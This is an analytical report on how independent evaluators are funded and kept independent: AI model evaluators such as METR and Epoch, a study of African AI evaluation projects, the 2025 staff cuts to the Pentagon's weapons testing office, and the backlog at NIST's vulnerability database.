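METR's rule on donations from staff at the companies it tests used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. It named such donations as one of its conflicting incentives, along with free access to models.

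The stricter rule may become expensive. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a report that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. It adds that a $6 billion share sale and a planned stock market listing are turning staff's paper wealth into money they can donate. The essay warns that these donors could become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee Anthropic.

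METR's rule excludes direct gifts from employees. As worded, it doesn't clearly cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund that independently chooses to support METR, or a gift from a former employee who still holds company shares. The first case matters in practice because METR takes money from pooled funds, although the fund's independence puts some distance between the employee and METR.

### What free access is worth

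METR still benefits from the companies whose models it tests, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free tokens (the units in which developers measure and charge for model use). METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Donors could replace only part of this support. If a developer stopped giving METR free tokens, a donor could pay for them instead, and METR could keep testing any model that the developer sells to the public. One run of Epoch's Erdős benchmark costs up to $20,400, so 50 tests of that size in a year would cost METR about $1 million.

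Evaluators cannot simply buy access to unreleased models or to the private information they need to judge a company's safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations so far have not included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to assess whether their safeguards are good enough. Even if METR's donations doubled, it could not test a model before release without the developer's permission.

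The two kinds of dependence therefore need different remedies. More donors would make METR less vulnerable to losing any one of them, and refusing company money removes a direct financial reason to please a developer. Neither protects METR if a developer reacts to a harsh report by offering less time with the next model or a more limited version of it. If METR can't remove a conflict, it promises to disclose it in the report concerned. Disclosure helps readers judge the finding, but the developer still controls METR's access to its models.

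Developers have kept wide discretion over when to use outside evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on its commitment to having third parties replicate its evaluations. OpenAI committed to work with third parties only if it decided that a release needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also describes outside assessments as something to use "where appropriate". Several developers have since pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies.

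### Evaluators that charge developers

Apollo Research and Irregular are commercial evaluators, which charge developers or take venture investment. Their contracts with developers are mostly private. One term that is public sets which OpenAI employees Apollo's assessors can approach directly, but it doesn't cover payment.

Epoch AI is a non-profit but takes paid work, and it publishes the principles it uses to choose clients. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and OpenAI paid it to develop the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and puts any profit into its public research. It seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

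These terms are sensible but leave room for judgement. Epoch asks about editorial independence before accepting a project, but it doesn't publish the contracts that would show how each client answered. It may also leave engagements under $30,000 off its public list. Epoch invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects this to give it more money when its work matters most. These shares also give it a small financial interest in the success of an industry it measures.

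The main argument for paid work is that fees can grow with the number of models developers release, whereas a grant stays the same size. A developer can also sign a contract as soon as it needs a test, without waiting for a foundation's next funding round. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends measures to build a market for evaluations, but also includes grants and government contracts as ways to fund them. Regulation may add to the demand. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and donors would have little reason to pay for this on behalf of some of the world's richest companies.

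A commercial evaluator with enough work can also use its clients' fees to pay better salaries. METR says that its research is limited mainly by its ability to grow its team, and that fundraising limits its hiring because pay at AI companies has risen so fast. It competes with developers for the same people, since checking a company's safety arguments requires understanding in detail how the company trains its models.

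Evaluators have few clients and sometimes have to give them bad news. An accountancy firm with 500 clients can afford to lose one, but an evaluator that specialises in the most advanced models has perhaps half a dozen possible customers. If one of them stops buying after a critical report, the evaluator may have to cut staff. To avoid this, it could choose a gentler test, accept a narrower question or agree to a late change in the wording of a summary.

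Paid work isn't necessarily steady either. Where no law requires an evaluation, a developer can cut its spending on outside tests in a bad year or when it is in a hurry. The evaluator then loses income just as the risk of a rushed release goes up.

Venture investment can ease this problem for a while. It lets a young company hire before it has contracts and turn down clients whose terms it dislikes. But investors expect growth, so the company has to find more customers, most obviously among developers and the businesses that use their models. A donor who wants the work to continue may accept a small, critical organisation, but an investor usually can't. An investor may also own shares in a developer that the evaluator tests.

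### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to limit these pressures themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest.

Several of the conditions concern what evaluators need to do their work. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. AEF-1 also calls for evaluators to control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how they present the results, and to be open about those methods.

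According to Dave and colleagues, the standard also has conditions on contingent compensation and recusal. Contingent compensation is payment that depends on the outcome, such as a bonus if the model passes. Recusal means that a person with a stake in the result, such as shares in the developer, steps aside from the evaluation.

Rules on contingent payment address the most direct conflict of interest. If a developer pays a flat fee of $300,000 whatever the evaluator finds, the payment doesn't depend on the result, but next year's contract may, and a standard for a single evaluation can't easily cover that. AEF-1 also does little to keep evaluators funded, since an organisation could meet every condition in one evaluation and then be unable to afford another.

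Adan and colleagues also object that well-resourced organisations drafted most of these standards. AEF-1 covers whether an evaluator's existing access to a model is good enough, but many evaluators have to get access first.

### Twelve African evaluation projects

Adan and colleagues address that difficulty in a November 2026 study. Their framework, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Its most useful idea is to distinguish design authority, which is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results, from infrastructure authority, which is control over computing, data, funding and model access. An evaluator with only design authority may not be able to run a well-designed test again.

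The researchers searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found over 200 candidates, examined 47 closely and kept 12. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to be judged on at least two parts of the framework. Three researchers coded every case independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They don't report how often they initially disagreed, which would have helped readers judge how reliable the categories are.

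Eight of the projects had an African evaluator that took part in testing models:

| Project | Source of money or computing | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI speech study | Hewlett Foundation grant | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | University computers and paid cloud services | African-led | High |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Microsoft credits | Partial | Partial |
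| AfroBench | Google and OpenAI credits | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Five short-term sources | External | Partial |
| Uhura | OpenAI credits | External | Partial |
| Kenya in joint tests of AI agents | Provided through the exercise | External | Minimal |
| Kenya in joint multilingual tests | Provided through the exercise | External | None |

No African author had a role in the design or analysis of two of the other four. The remaining two reviewed other people's evaluations or evidence without running a model.

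The main pattern is that control over design never raised independence above "partial" unless the team also controlled infrastructure. Adan and colleagues admit that this is partly due to their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They call it a documented pattern and make no statistical claim for it.

African researchers designed Uhura, a benchmark for six African languages, but they tested OpenAI's models with free credits from the company, and several of their co-authors worked there. They published independently, yet OpenAI could have ended the work by withdrawing access.

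The study also looked at three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. Kenya first annotated answers in Kiswahili, and its role later expanded to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the records don't show it running a model in either exercise. They also don't show Canada, a richer country, running one, so a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country chose its role.

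### Whether project grants can sustain a programme

Adan and colleagues also argue that funding tied to single projects can produce good individual evaluations but suits a standing programme poorly, because evaluators need to keep monitoring models across updates and building expertise after a project's funding ends. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* similarly criticises philanthropy as "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes a common fund paid for by developers.

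The African cases give the argument some support. The five benchmarking projects document no access to computing beyond their current work. The access programmes they used do not renew automatically, and IrokoBench had to combine support from five sources. None of the twelve cases documents having dedicated computing, a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years all at once. Kenya's institute comes closest, lacking only documented dedicated computing.

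But the study overstates its evidence when it says that all twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, because only nine clearly did. By its own account, SAfriSenti used university computers, had no specific funding, and was limited mainly by its reliance on volunteers. The two reviews needed only public documents.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. The researchers looked only for projects, so they had no African programme with steady funding to compare them with. They also didn't track which teams stopped when the money ran out. At least one group kept going. Masakhane, an African research community, was behind Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, all on short-term support. This shows that people and skills can outlast a grant, but not that Masakhane could afford to rerun all three benchmarks on every new model, as a monitoring programme would have to.

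The way Adan and colleagues code grants makes the claim even harder to test. They treat a philanthropic grant as infrastructure that the evaluator controls, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Credits from a technology company count as partial control at best. This method is a fair measure of freedom from interference during the work, but it ignores what happens afterwards. Sunbird therefore gets a "high" rating for independence even though it can continue its work only if it wins another grant. The study's own definition of independent evaluation requires continuity, so the rating leaves out the weakness at issue in the argument about project grants.

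The two "high" ratings also provide little evidence about testing a powerful developer's product. Sunbird trained the speech models it evaluated, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing models on its own and rented computers. Neither needed permission from a company that might dislike the results. METR's position is closer to Uhura's, though METR has far more money.

METR and Epoch are better evidence on whether philanthropy can pay for a standing programme, and they suggest it can. METR lists 25 technical staff and has relied mainly on donations, while Epoch has received repeated large grants for general support since 2023. Such funding lets an organisation keep its staff between projects and choose which test to run next. The study's argument is therefore strongest against short grants for a single project, and much weaker against large general-support grants that donors renew.

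Short grants are common even when a regulator needs the results. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a $200,000 grant to the non-profit Apart Research for a six-month task force. The task force was to test how AI models manipulate people and to provide the European AI Office with measurements it could use before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Office will need to repeat those tests on models released after August, when the task force will have ended.

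## The Pentagon's weapons testing office after the 2025 cuts

The US Department of Defense has an evaluator with more power than the AI evaluators described so far, none of which can hold back a product. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions, and the department can't legally start full-scale production of a major weapon until the director has reported on it. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered most of the office's staff removed, but he could not remove the legal requirement, so the office had to keep producing its evaluations with far fewer people.

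### What the office does

Congress created the office in 1983, with the Senate voting 91 to 5 in favor. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, trace the decision to malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The magazine feature *Test subject* reports that lawmakers had also learned of missile tests against dummy targets that bore little resemblance to a Soviet jet. William Roth, a Republican senator, described the prevailing attitude as "Buy it now, Band-Aid it later".

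The military services run operational tests, and DOT&E checks their work. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, its director must approve the test plan for a major programme, including the planned funding, in writing before testing starts. The director also decides how many units of a weapon the department buys for testing. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the tests, and computer simulation alone doesn't count as an operational test.

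The director can send observers, see any relevant record and speak to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval, according to the copy of the law in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. After testing, the director gives an opinion on whether the tests were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

DOT&E has its own budget, while the money for tests comes from the budget of the weapon being tested. Cutting DOT&E therefore removes the people who judge whether the navy fired enough missiles at a realistic target, without directly stopping the navy from firing them.

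### Which decisions wait for the report

Manufacturers first make a new weapon in small batches, a stage called low-rate initial production. The department can't make a final decision to move past this stage until the director's report has reached both the defence secretary and the defence committees in Congress. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, a 2026 copy of the law, still contains this condition. The U.S. Code has a similar rule for live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a vehicle with the munitions it would face in combat, or fire a new missile at a realistic target. The defence secretary can waive live-fire tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

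The production rule is fail-closed, in that the department cannot mass-produce a weapon until Congress has received the director's report. But the report does not have to be favourable, so the department can still mass-produce a weapon that the director considers unsuitable.

The department can also put a weapon into use before it decides on full production. In that case the director must report "as soon as practicable" afterwards, so early use can go ahead without the report.

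A growing number of programmes avoid the standard process. The "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that skips some of the usual steps, falls outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although the director can choose to put individual programmes under oversight.

### The order of May 2025

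Hegseth's 27 May memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It gave managers seven days to send layoff notices to the other civilians and end all contractor support. The office's senior executives went on leave at once, and Carroll Quade, a navy testing official, became acting director. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy defence secretary.

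Estimates of the cut differ because they use different starting figures. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, so a limit of 30 civilians was a cut of 76%. Only 106 of those posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the loss of actual civilian staff was about 72%. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's lower starting figure of 94 people, including 12 from the military. On that count, the office lost just over half its staff if all 15 military posts were filled after the cut.

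Warren and Norcross put the budget cut at almost 80%. DefenseScoop reported that Congress had provided nearly $350 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2025. Hegseth said the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year, which is over 85% of that sum. Civilian pay can account for only a small part of that saving. Even at an assumed $250,000 each, which is generous, the 96 posts would cost $24 million a year. The rest would have to come from contracts and testing programmes.

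In his memo, Hegseth attributed the cuts to an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the deployment of weapons. He said he wanted to ensure "that warfighters get what they need faster", DefenseScoop reported. In November 2025 he announced a wider overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons, and told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

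There is a serious argument for speed, because a soldier who waits three years for a thoroughly tested radio has to use the old one in the meantime, and test reports don't include the harm from that delay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also criticized weapons testing in December 2025. But it recommended that the department involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds, which would take more of the testers' time. The department fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, but Warren and Norcross write that it had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

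Hegseth's trade-off is also a poor argument for cutting this office. Operational tests measure the chance that a weapon will fail in combat, which is a large part of the operational risk he wants to reduce. Less testing may get a weapon to troops sooner, but their commanders will know less about when it is likely to fail.

It is also unclear how much of the office's work was optional. By law, the director must monitor and review all operational testing in the department. Oversight of the faster route is the clearest example of work outside the formal mandate, but Congress had specifically funded it. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of those programmes, slightly more than the US AI testing centre receives in a year.

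### What the GAO found

From January to June 2026, the GAO examined the reorganisation for its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It compared staffing data from before and after the order and interviewed officials from DOT&E, the deputy defence secretary's office and the agency that handled the layoffs. It also examined records from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit research centre that supplied most of DOT&E's analytical support and stored its test data. The department sent technical comments on a draft.

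The GAO's table of authorised civilian posts shows where the losses fell:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

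The May figures add up to 89, not 126. The other 37 posts may have belonged to units that the reorganisation closed, but the table includes no explanation for the gap. Cyber assessment had nearly recovered by January, but land warfare still had about a quarter of its earlier posts.

The department issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025. The notices stopped in November because a continuing resolution paused layoffs across the government. Such stopgap budgets usually make evaluators' work harder, but this one protected the remaining staff's jobs.

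The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in each of the four years before the drop. Some programmes left the list because testing had finished or the department had cancelled them or merged them with others. Others left because DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The drop therefore overstates the loss of useful checking, though by how much is unclear.

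The list is shorter, but each post has more programmes to cover. By the table's figures, the number of programmes per post rose from about 3.0 (265 ÷ 89) to 3.8 (173 ÷ 45), an increase of 29%. If the office started with 126 posts, the increase is 83%. Both calculations include administrative staff and exclude contractors. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, the contractors had often supplied expertise that the office's own staff lacked.

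The remaining action officers, who assess individual weapons, told the GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The GAO concluded that staff had taken on more work than they could handle. The areas where the office lacked specialists included electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's radar and radios.

Ending the contracts cut action officers off from the test data at the Institute for Defense Analyses for about two months, just as they were taking over programmes from colleagues who had left. It also left the office with fewer secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified weapons.

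The office also lost standing with the military services. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, which put them roughly level with a two-star general. The GAO found that this rank had helped persuade the services that DOT&E mattered in decisions about testing. The reorganisation abolished those posts and gave the deputies' duties to action officers, who took them on alongside their existing jobs and had no supervisory authority. An action officer who thinks a test is too easy now has to argue with people who far outrank everyone in the office except the director.

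In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes (14%) on the faster acquisition route. This single count doesn't show how much the reorganisation reduced coverage, and the law hadn't required the office to oversee these programmes before the cuts either. Action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The services have more reason to do so if staff shortages at the office slow testing on the standard route.

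The GAO says the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but its summary gives no example of a weapon that reached troops sooner as a result. The office also gained a technical director and a unit for space and strategic weapons.

The accounts of overload are credible because the staffing figures and the loss of data access support them, although the people who gave them had just lost colleagues and had an interest in getting them back. The GAO has much less direct evidence about the quality of the office's finished reports, since it was studying the capacity for oversight.

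### How a required report can lose its depth

DOT&E can avoid the queue that a fail-closed rule normally creates by taking programmes off its list or spending less time on those that remain. The law requires a report on each major programme but doesn't specify how many days an officer must spend on it, how many tests someone must watch, or what the officer must know about the weapon.

Suppose an officer who specialises in armoured vehicles takes over reviewing the tests of a new radar jammer. The navy proposes ten trials against an older kind of radar. An electronic warfare specialist would ask for trials against the newest kind too, but this officer doesn't know to ask and has three other programmes to review that month. The director approves the plan on the officer's advice. The jammer passes all ten trials, and the director reports to Congress on time that the testing was adequate. The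 department has now met every legal condition for full production, but nobody knows whether the jammer works against the newest radar, which it is most likely to face.

The example is invented, but action officers described the same danger to the GAO: weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. If the director had reported the jammer's weakness, commanders could have planned around it and Congress could have paid for a fix. An officer who knows less about a weapon is likely to report fewer problems, so a reader could take a shallow review as evidence that the weapon works well.

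The office can still make specific criticisms after the cuts. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 came out in March 2026, after the legal deadline of 31 January. In it, the office told the air force to finish adequate testing of a new fuse for its largest bunker-busting bomb and to keep funding the tests, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze*. The reports therefore haven't become a formality, but this example can't show how many other problems the office missed.

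Military Times points out that the GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any weapon had reached troops with an undetected fault. This is only weak reassurance, because the GAO reported 13 months after the order, and a weapon that officers reviewed in that time may not see combat for years. If it then fails, investigators would have to show that a fuller review would have caught the fault to link the failure to the cuts.

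There is even less evidence about AI-enabled weapons. The reorganisation closed the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and its work on AI may have stopped or passed to other units. The recovery in cyber posts might help, since some cyber specialists could also test software that uses AI, but it isn't evidence that any of them are doing so.

### What Congress and the department have done since

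Congress objected to the cuts early. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain them when the need for independent testing was growing, as Bertuca (2025) reported in *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging".

The law already entitled the director to "sufficient professional staff" when Hegseth ordered the cuts, but this didn't prevent them. In December 2025 Congress required the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the office to do its job, and to fund contracts with research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. But Congress didn't define "enough", and the secretary who makes the request also ordered the cuts and runs the department that buys the weapons.

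Congress wrote a more precise protection for seven testing programmes, including those for cyber assessment and aircraft survivability. According to Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the secretary may not shrink, merge or transfer them before the end of September 2027 unless he sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. He must also give the director the money and staff to maintain them. The restriction is easier to enforce than a promise of sufficient funding, because Congress can see whether a named programme still exists. These protections don't cover the action officers who review individual weapons.

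The administration has proposed cutting the office's 2027 budget by two thirds, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of a report by the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. Such a cut could make the new duty harder to carry out. This second-hand account doesn't make clear how the proposal relates to the cut of almost 80% in 2025.

Congress also told the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May. In June the office was analysing its staffing and workload, and its director, Amy Henninger, was trying to turn the deputy roles into senior supervisory posts. The GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of the faster route and whether the department needs its own store of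 test data.

On 30 July 2026 Henninger restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military-standard access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details from the reports into a picture of American weaknesses. That concern is plausible for some technical details, but it is harder to see how it justifies restricting all of the reports, many of which foreign governments have presumably already saved.

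Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes online publication as a legal obligation. The section of the law on the annual report doesn't mention a website, but it requires the director to give Congress a version without "safeguarding or dissemination controls". Warren and Norcross argue that Congress has always intended these reports to be public.

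In their August letter, they asked Hegseth to restore the reports, reverse the cuts and answer 26 questions by 26 August. One question was whether the services or defence companies helped choose which programmes left the oversight list. If they did, the organisations under review would have helped decide which programmes avoided review. Comparing the office's work before and after the cuts would be one of the simplest ways for outsiders to find out whether its reviews have become less thorough, but the restriction on the annual reports makes this harder.

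## The US vulnerability database after its 2024 funding gap

NIST, the agency that houses the US government's AI testing centre, also runs the National Vulnerability Database, a free public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. In February 2024 the database's analysts almost stopped work, in the same budget year that another agency stopped paying about half of its costs. The damage from the Pentagon cuts is hard to measure because the testing office kept issuing reports, but anyone can measure the damage to the database by counting the flaws that nobody has analysed.

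### From a named flaw to a patch

When a researcher or a software company finds a security flaw, one of more than 530 authorised organisations gives it an identifier, such as CVE-2017-0144, and publishes a short record. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a list started in 1999. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, helps run the list under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The identifiers let governments, companies and researchers know they are discussing the same flaw, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

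People need more than an identifier to judge how urgent a flaw is. NIST's database copies each new record within about an hour. Analysts employed by a contractor then add a severity score, a category for the cause, links to public references and a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions. NIST calls this "enrichment". The product list takes the most time because analysts have to match each product to a standard dictionary of names and often add missing entries by hand.

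Suppose a hospital runs 3,000 programs. Its scanning software compares them with the database's product lists, and the IT team patches the flaws with the highest scores first. If the database has no product list for a flaw, the scanner may miss it, even though attackers can read about it on the public list. The system is fail-open, meaning nobody has to stop selling or using a program because its flaws haven't been analyzed yet.

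NIST counted around 300,000 visitors a day to the database in spring 2026. Federal agencies need its data to meet legal deadlines. Civilian agencies used to have two weeks to fix any flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers already exploit. In June 2026, CISA told them to base deadlines on several factors instead, which can mean a few days for the most dangerous flaws.

### Nine months without a full team

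The fullest account of the gap is *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog. The office interviewed managers and analysts, read contracts and meeting notes, and examined the database's records.

The trouble started in January 2021, when a larger company bought the contractor that supplied the analysts. NIST had awarded the work under rules that reserve it for small businesses, so the contractor could not compete for the next contract. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, which gave them about 19 months to find a replacement.

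CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million to the database in fiscal 2023, about half of its total funding, and nothing in fiscal 2024. The Inspector General does not explain why CISA stopped contributing.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | NIST's managers know that the contractor can't compete for renewal |
| Fiscal 2024 (from October 2023) | CISA does not renew its contribution |
| February 2024 | The contract lapses and analysis nearly stops |
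| More than a month later | NIST's leaders transfer money for a new contract |
| May 2024 | NIST awards the contract and promises to clear the backlog by the end of September |
| Start of June 2024 | The backlog is about 13,000 flaws |
| November 2024 | The new team is fully trained |
| End of 2025 | The backlog is over 27,000 flaws |

Press accounts disagree about when the backlog stood at 13,000 flaws. The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* dates it to February 2024, which would mean the backlog existed before the work stopped. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* places it at about the time of the new contract. The Inspector General gives the start of June 2024, a few weeks after the award, so Help Net Security is right and the backlog built up in about four months.

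Funding resumed a little over a month after it lapsed, but the database lacked a full team for about nine months. Most of the difference was spent training new analysts, who needed until November to learn work that the previous analysts already knew.

### How much of this was about money

NIST and the Inspector General disagree about whether the division responsible for the database asked for more money. According to the Inspector General, the division chief was unwilling to request more, citing other priorities. In comments attached to the evaluation, NIST's lawyers reply that the division did ask for more and that NIST's laboratory budget had fallen by about $20 million. They add that the database received one-off sums of $2.285 million in fiscal 2024 and $2.0 million in fiscal 2025. Those sums would have replaced 60% and 53% of CISA's contribution, respectively. The two accounts could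 both be true if the requests came late, but neither includes the dates of the requests.

Even with CISA's money, NIST would have needed a new contractor by February. A financial reserve could have covered the missing contribution but couldn't have supplied trained analysts. This part of the failure was managerial, and NIST made it worse after the new contract began. It had no strategic plan for the database and gave analysts other jobs, such as answering emails, while the backlog grew.

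NIST was also slow to accept help. In May 2024 CISA began publishing its own analysis of new flaws, using the same contractor as NIST. NIST did not use this work until March 2025, because its software could not show which agency had done it. The Inspector General found at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies had done the same task for the same flaw, at a cost to NIST of about $200,000. It also estimated that NIST could free up $800,000 over two years by calculating fewer severity scores. That is $400,000 a year, or roughly a tenth of what CISA used to pay. Better management could have shortened the gap considerably, but these savings would not have covered the budget shortfall.

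Management also affected the most urgent work. The Inspector General's staff looked at 226 flaws that attackers were already exploiting and found that NIST had taken more than one weekday to analyse 34% of them. They chose the one-weekday standard because NIST had never set a deadline.

NIST's lawyers also blame the growth in reported flaws, which they link to the spread of AI. But the timing doesn't fit the start of the backlog, which began when the contract lapsed. The Inspector General found that analysts could generally keep up before 2024, although CSO Online's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026) cites practitioners who think the backlog had been building for years.

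Growth in reported flaws does explain much of what happened later. In 2025, with a trained team, NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws, 45% more than in any earlier year. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the number reported that year at 48,171. The shortfall of about 6,000 suggests the backlog was near 21,000 at the start of the year. On that rough estimate, a little over three quarters of the final backlog built up in 2024, during the gap and the months when the new team was learning the job.

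### Why the backlog could not clear

The time needed to clear a backlog depends on how much capacity is left over once the team has dealt with new arrivals:

Months to clear = backlog ÷ (flaws analysed per month − new flaws per month)

The Inspector General calculated that NIST needed to analyse about 6,200 flaws a month to meet its September 2024 target. Clearing the backlog of 13,000 in four months would take 3,250 a month, which leaves about 2,950 for new flaws. NIST had never analysed more than 5,000 in a month. The Inspector General estimated that a fully trained team doing nothing else could have managed 5,300, which would have reduced the backlog by about 2,350 a month. At that rate, NIST would have missed the target but cleared the backlog in about five and a half months, by mid-November. In reality, the new team was only finishing its training by the end of the year.

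Reports of new flaws then rose quickly. The Inspector General projected more than 60,000 for 2026. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that the count had already passed 67,000 by mid-September, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. Both articles attribute part of the rise to AI tools that find flaws faster. The table is based on NIST analysing 5,000 flaws every month, a generous assumption given its 2025 average of about 3,500.

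| New flaws per month | Basis | Time to clear 13,000 | Time to clear 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,950 | Implied for summer 2024 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 4,000 | Average for 2025 | 13 months | 27 months |
| 5,000 | 60,000 a year | Never | Never |
| 8,000 | 96,000 a year | Never; grows by 3,000 a month | Never; grows by 3,000 a month |

If arrivals rise by about a third, from 2,950 to 4,000 a month, NIST's spare capacity halves and the backlog takes twice as long to clear. At 5,000 a month, NIST has no spare capacity and the backlog doesn't shrink. At 8,000, NIST would add a second backlog of 27,000 in nine months.

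Even if NIST had doubled its 2025 output and analysed about 7,000 flaws a month, it would still have fallen behind. Restoring CISA's contribution in 2026 would therefore probably not have been enough unless NIST also changed its methods. The same money in early 2024, with a contractor ready to start, might have prevented most of the backlog.

### What users lost in April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. NIST (2026) announced that it would give priority to flaws that attackers already exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Other flaws stay on the list without analysis, although users can request it by email. NIST also moved its backlog of unanalysed flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a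 conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

The official queue shrank without anyone analysing the flaws in it, much as the Pentagon's testing office reduced its workload by taking weapons off its list. NIST had to make some choice like this by then, and its priorities are sensible. But people who use less common products may get warnings late or not at all. If no federal agency uses a hospital's scheduling program, for example, NIST may never analyse a flaw in it unless the program counts as critical or attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

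Product lists are the hardest part to replace. CISA stopped making them in December 2024, partly because they took so long to make, leaving NIST as the only government source. Software companies can submit their own, but even large companies struggle with the required format. Tom Alrich, who leads a group developing a different kind of product identifier, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records have no machine-readable identifier. Users then have to match records to products themselves or pay a commercial supplier.

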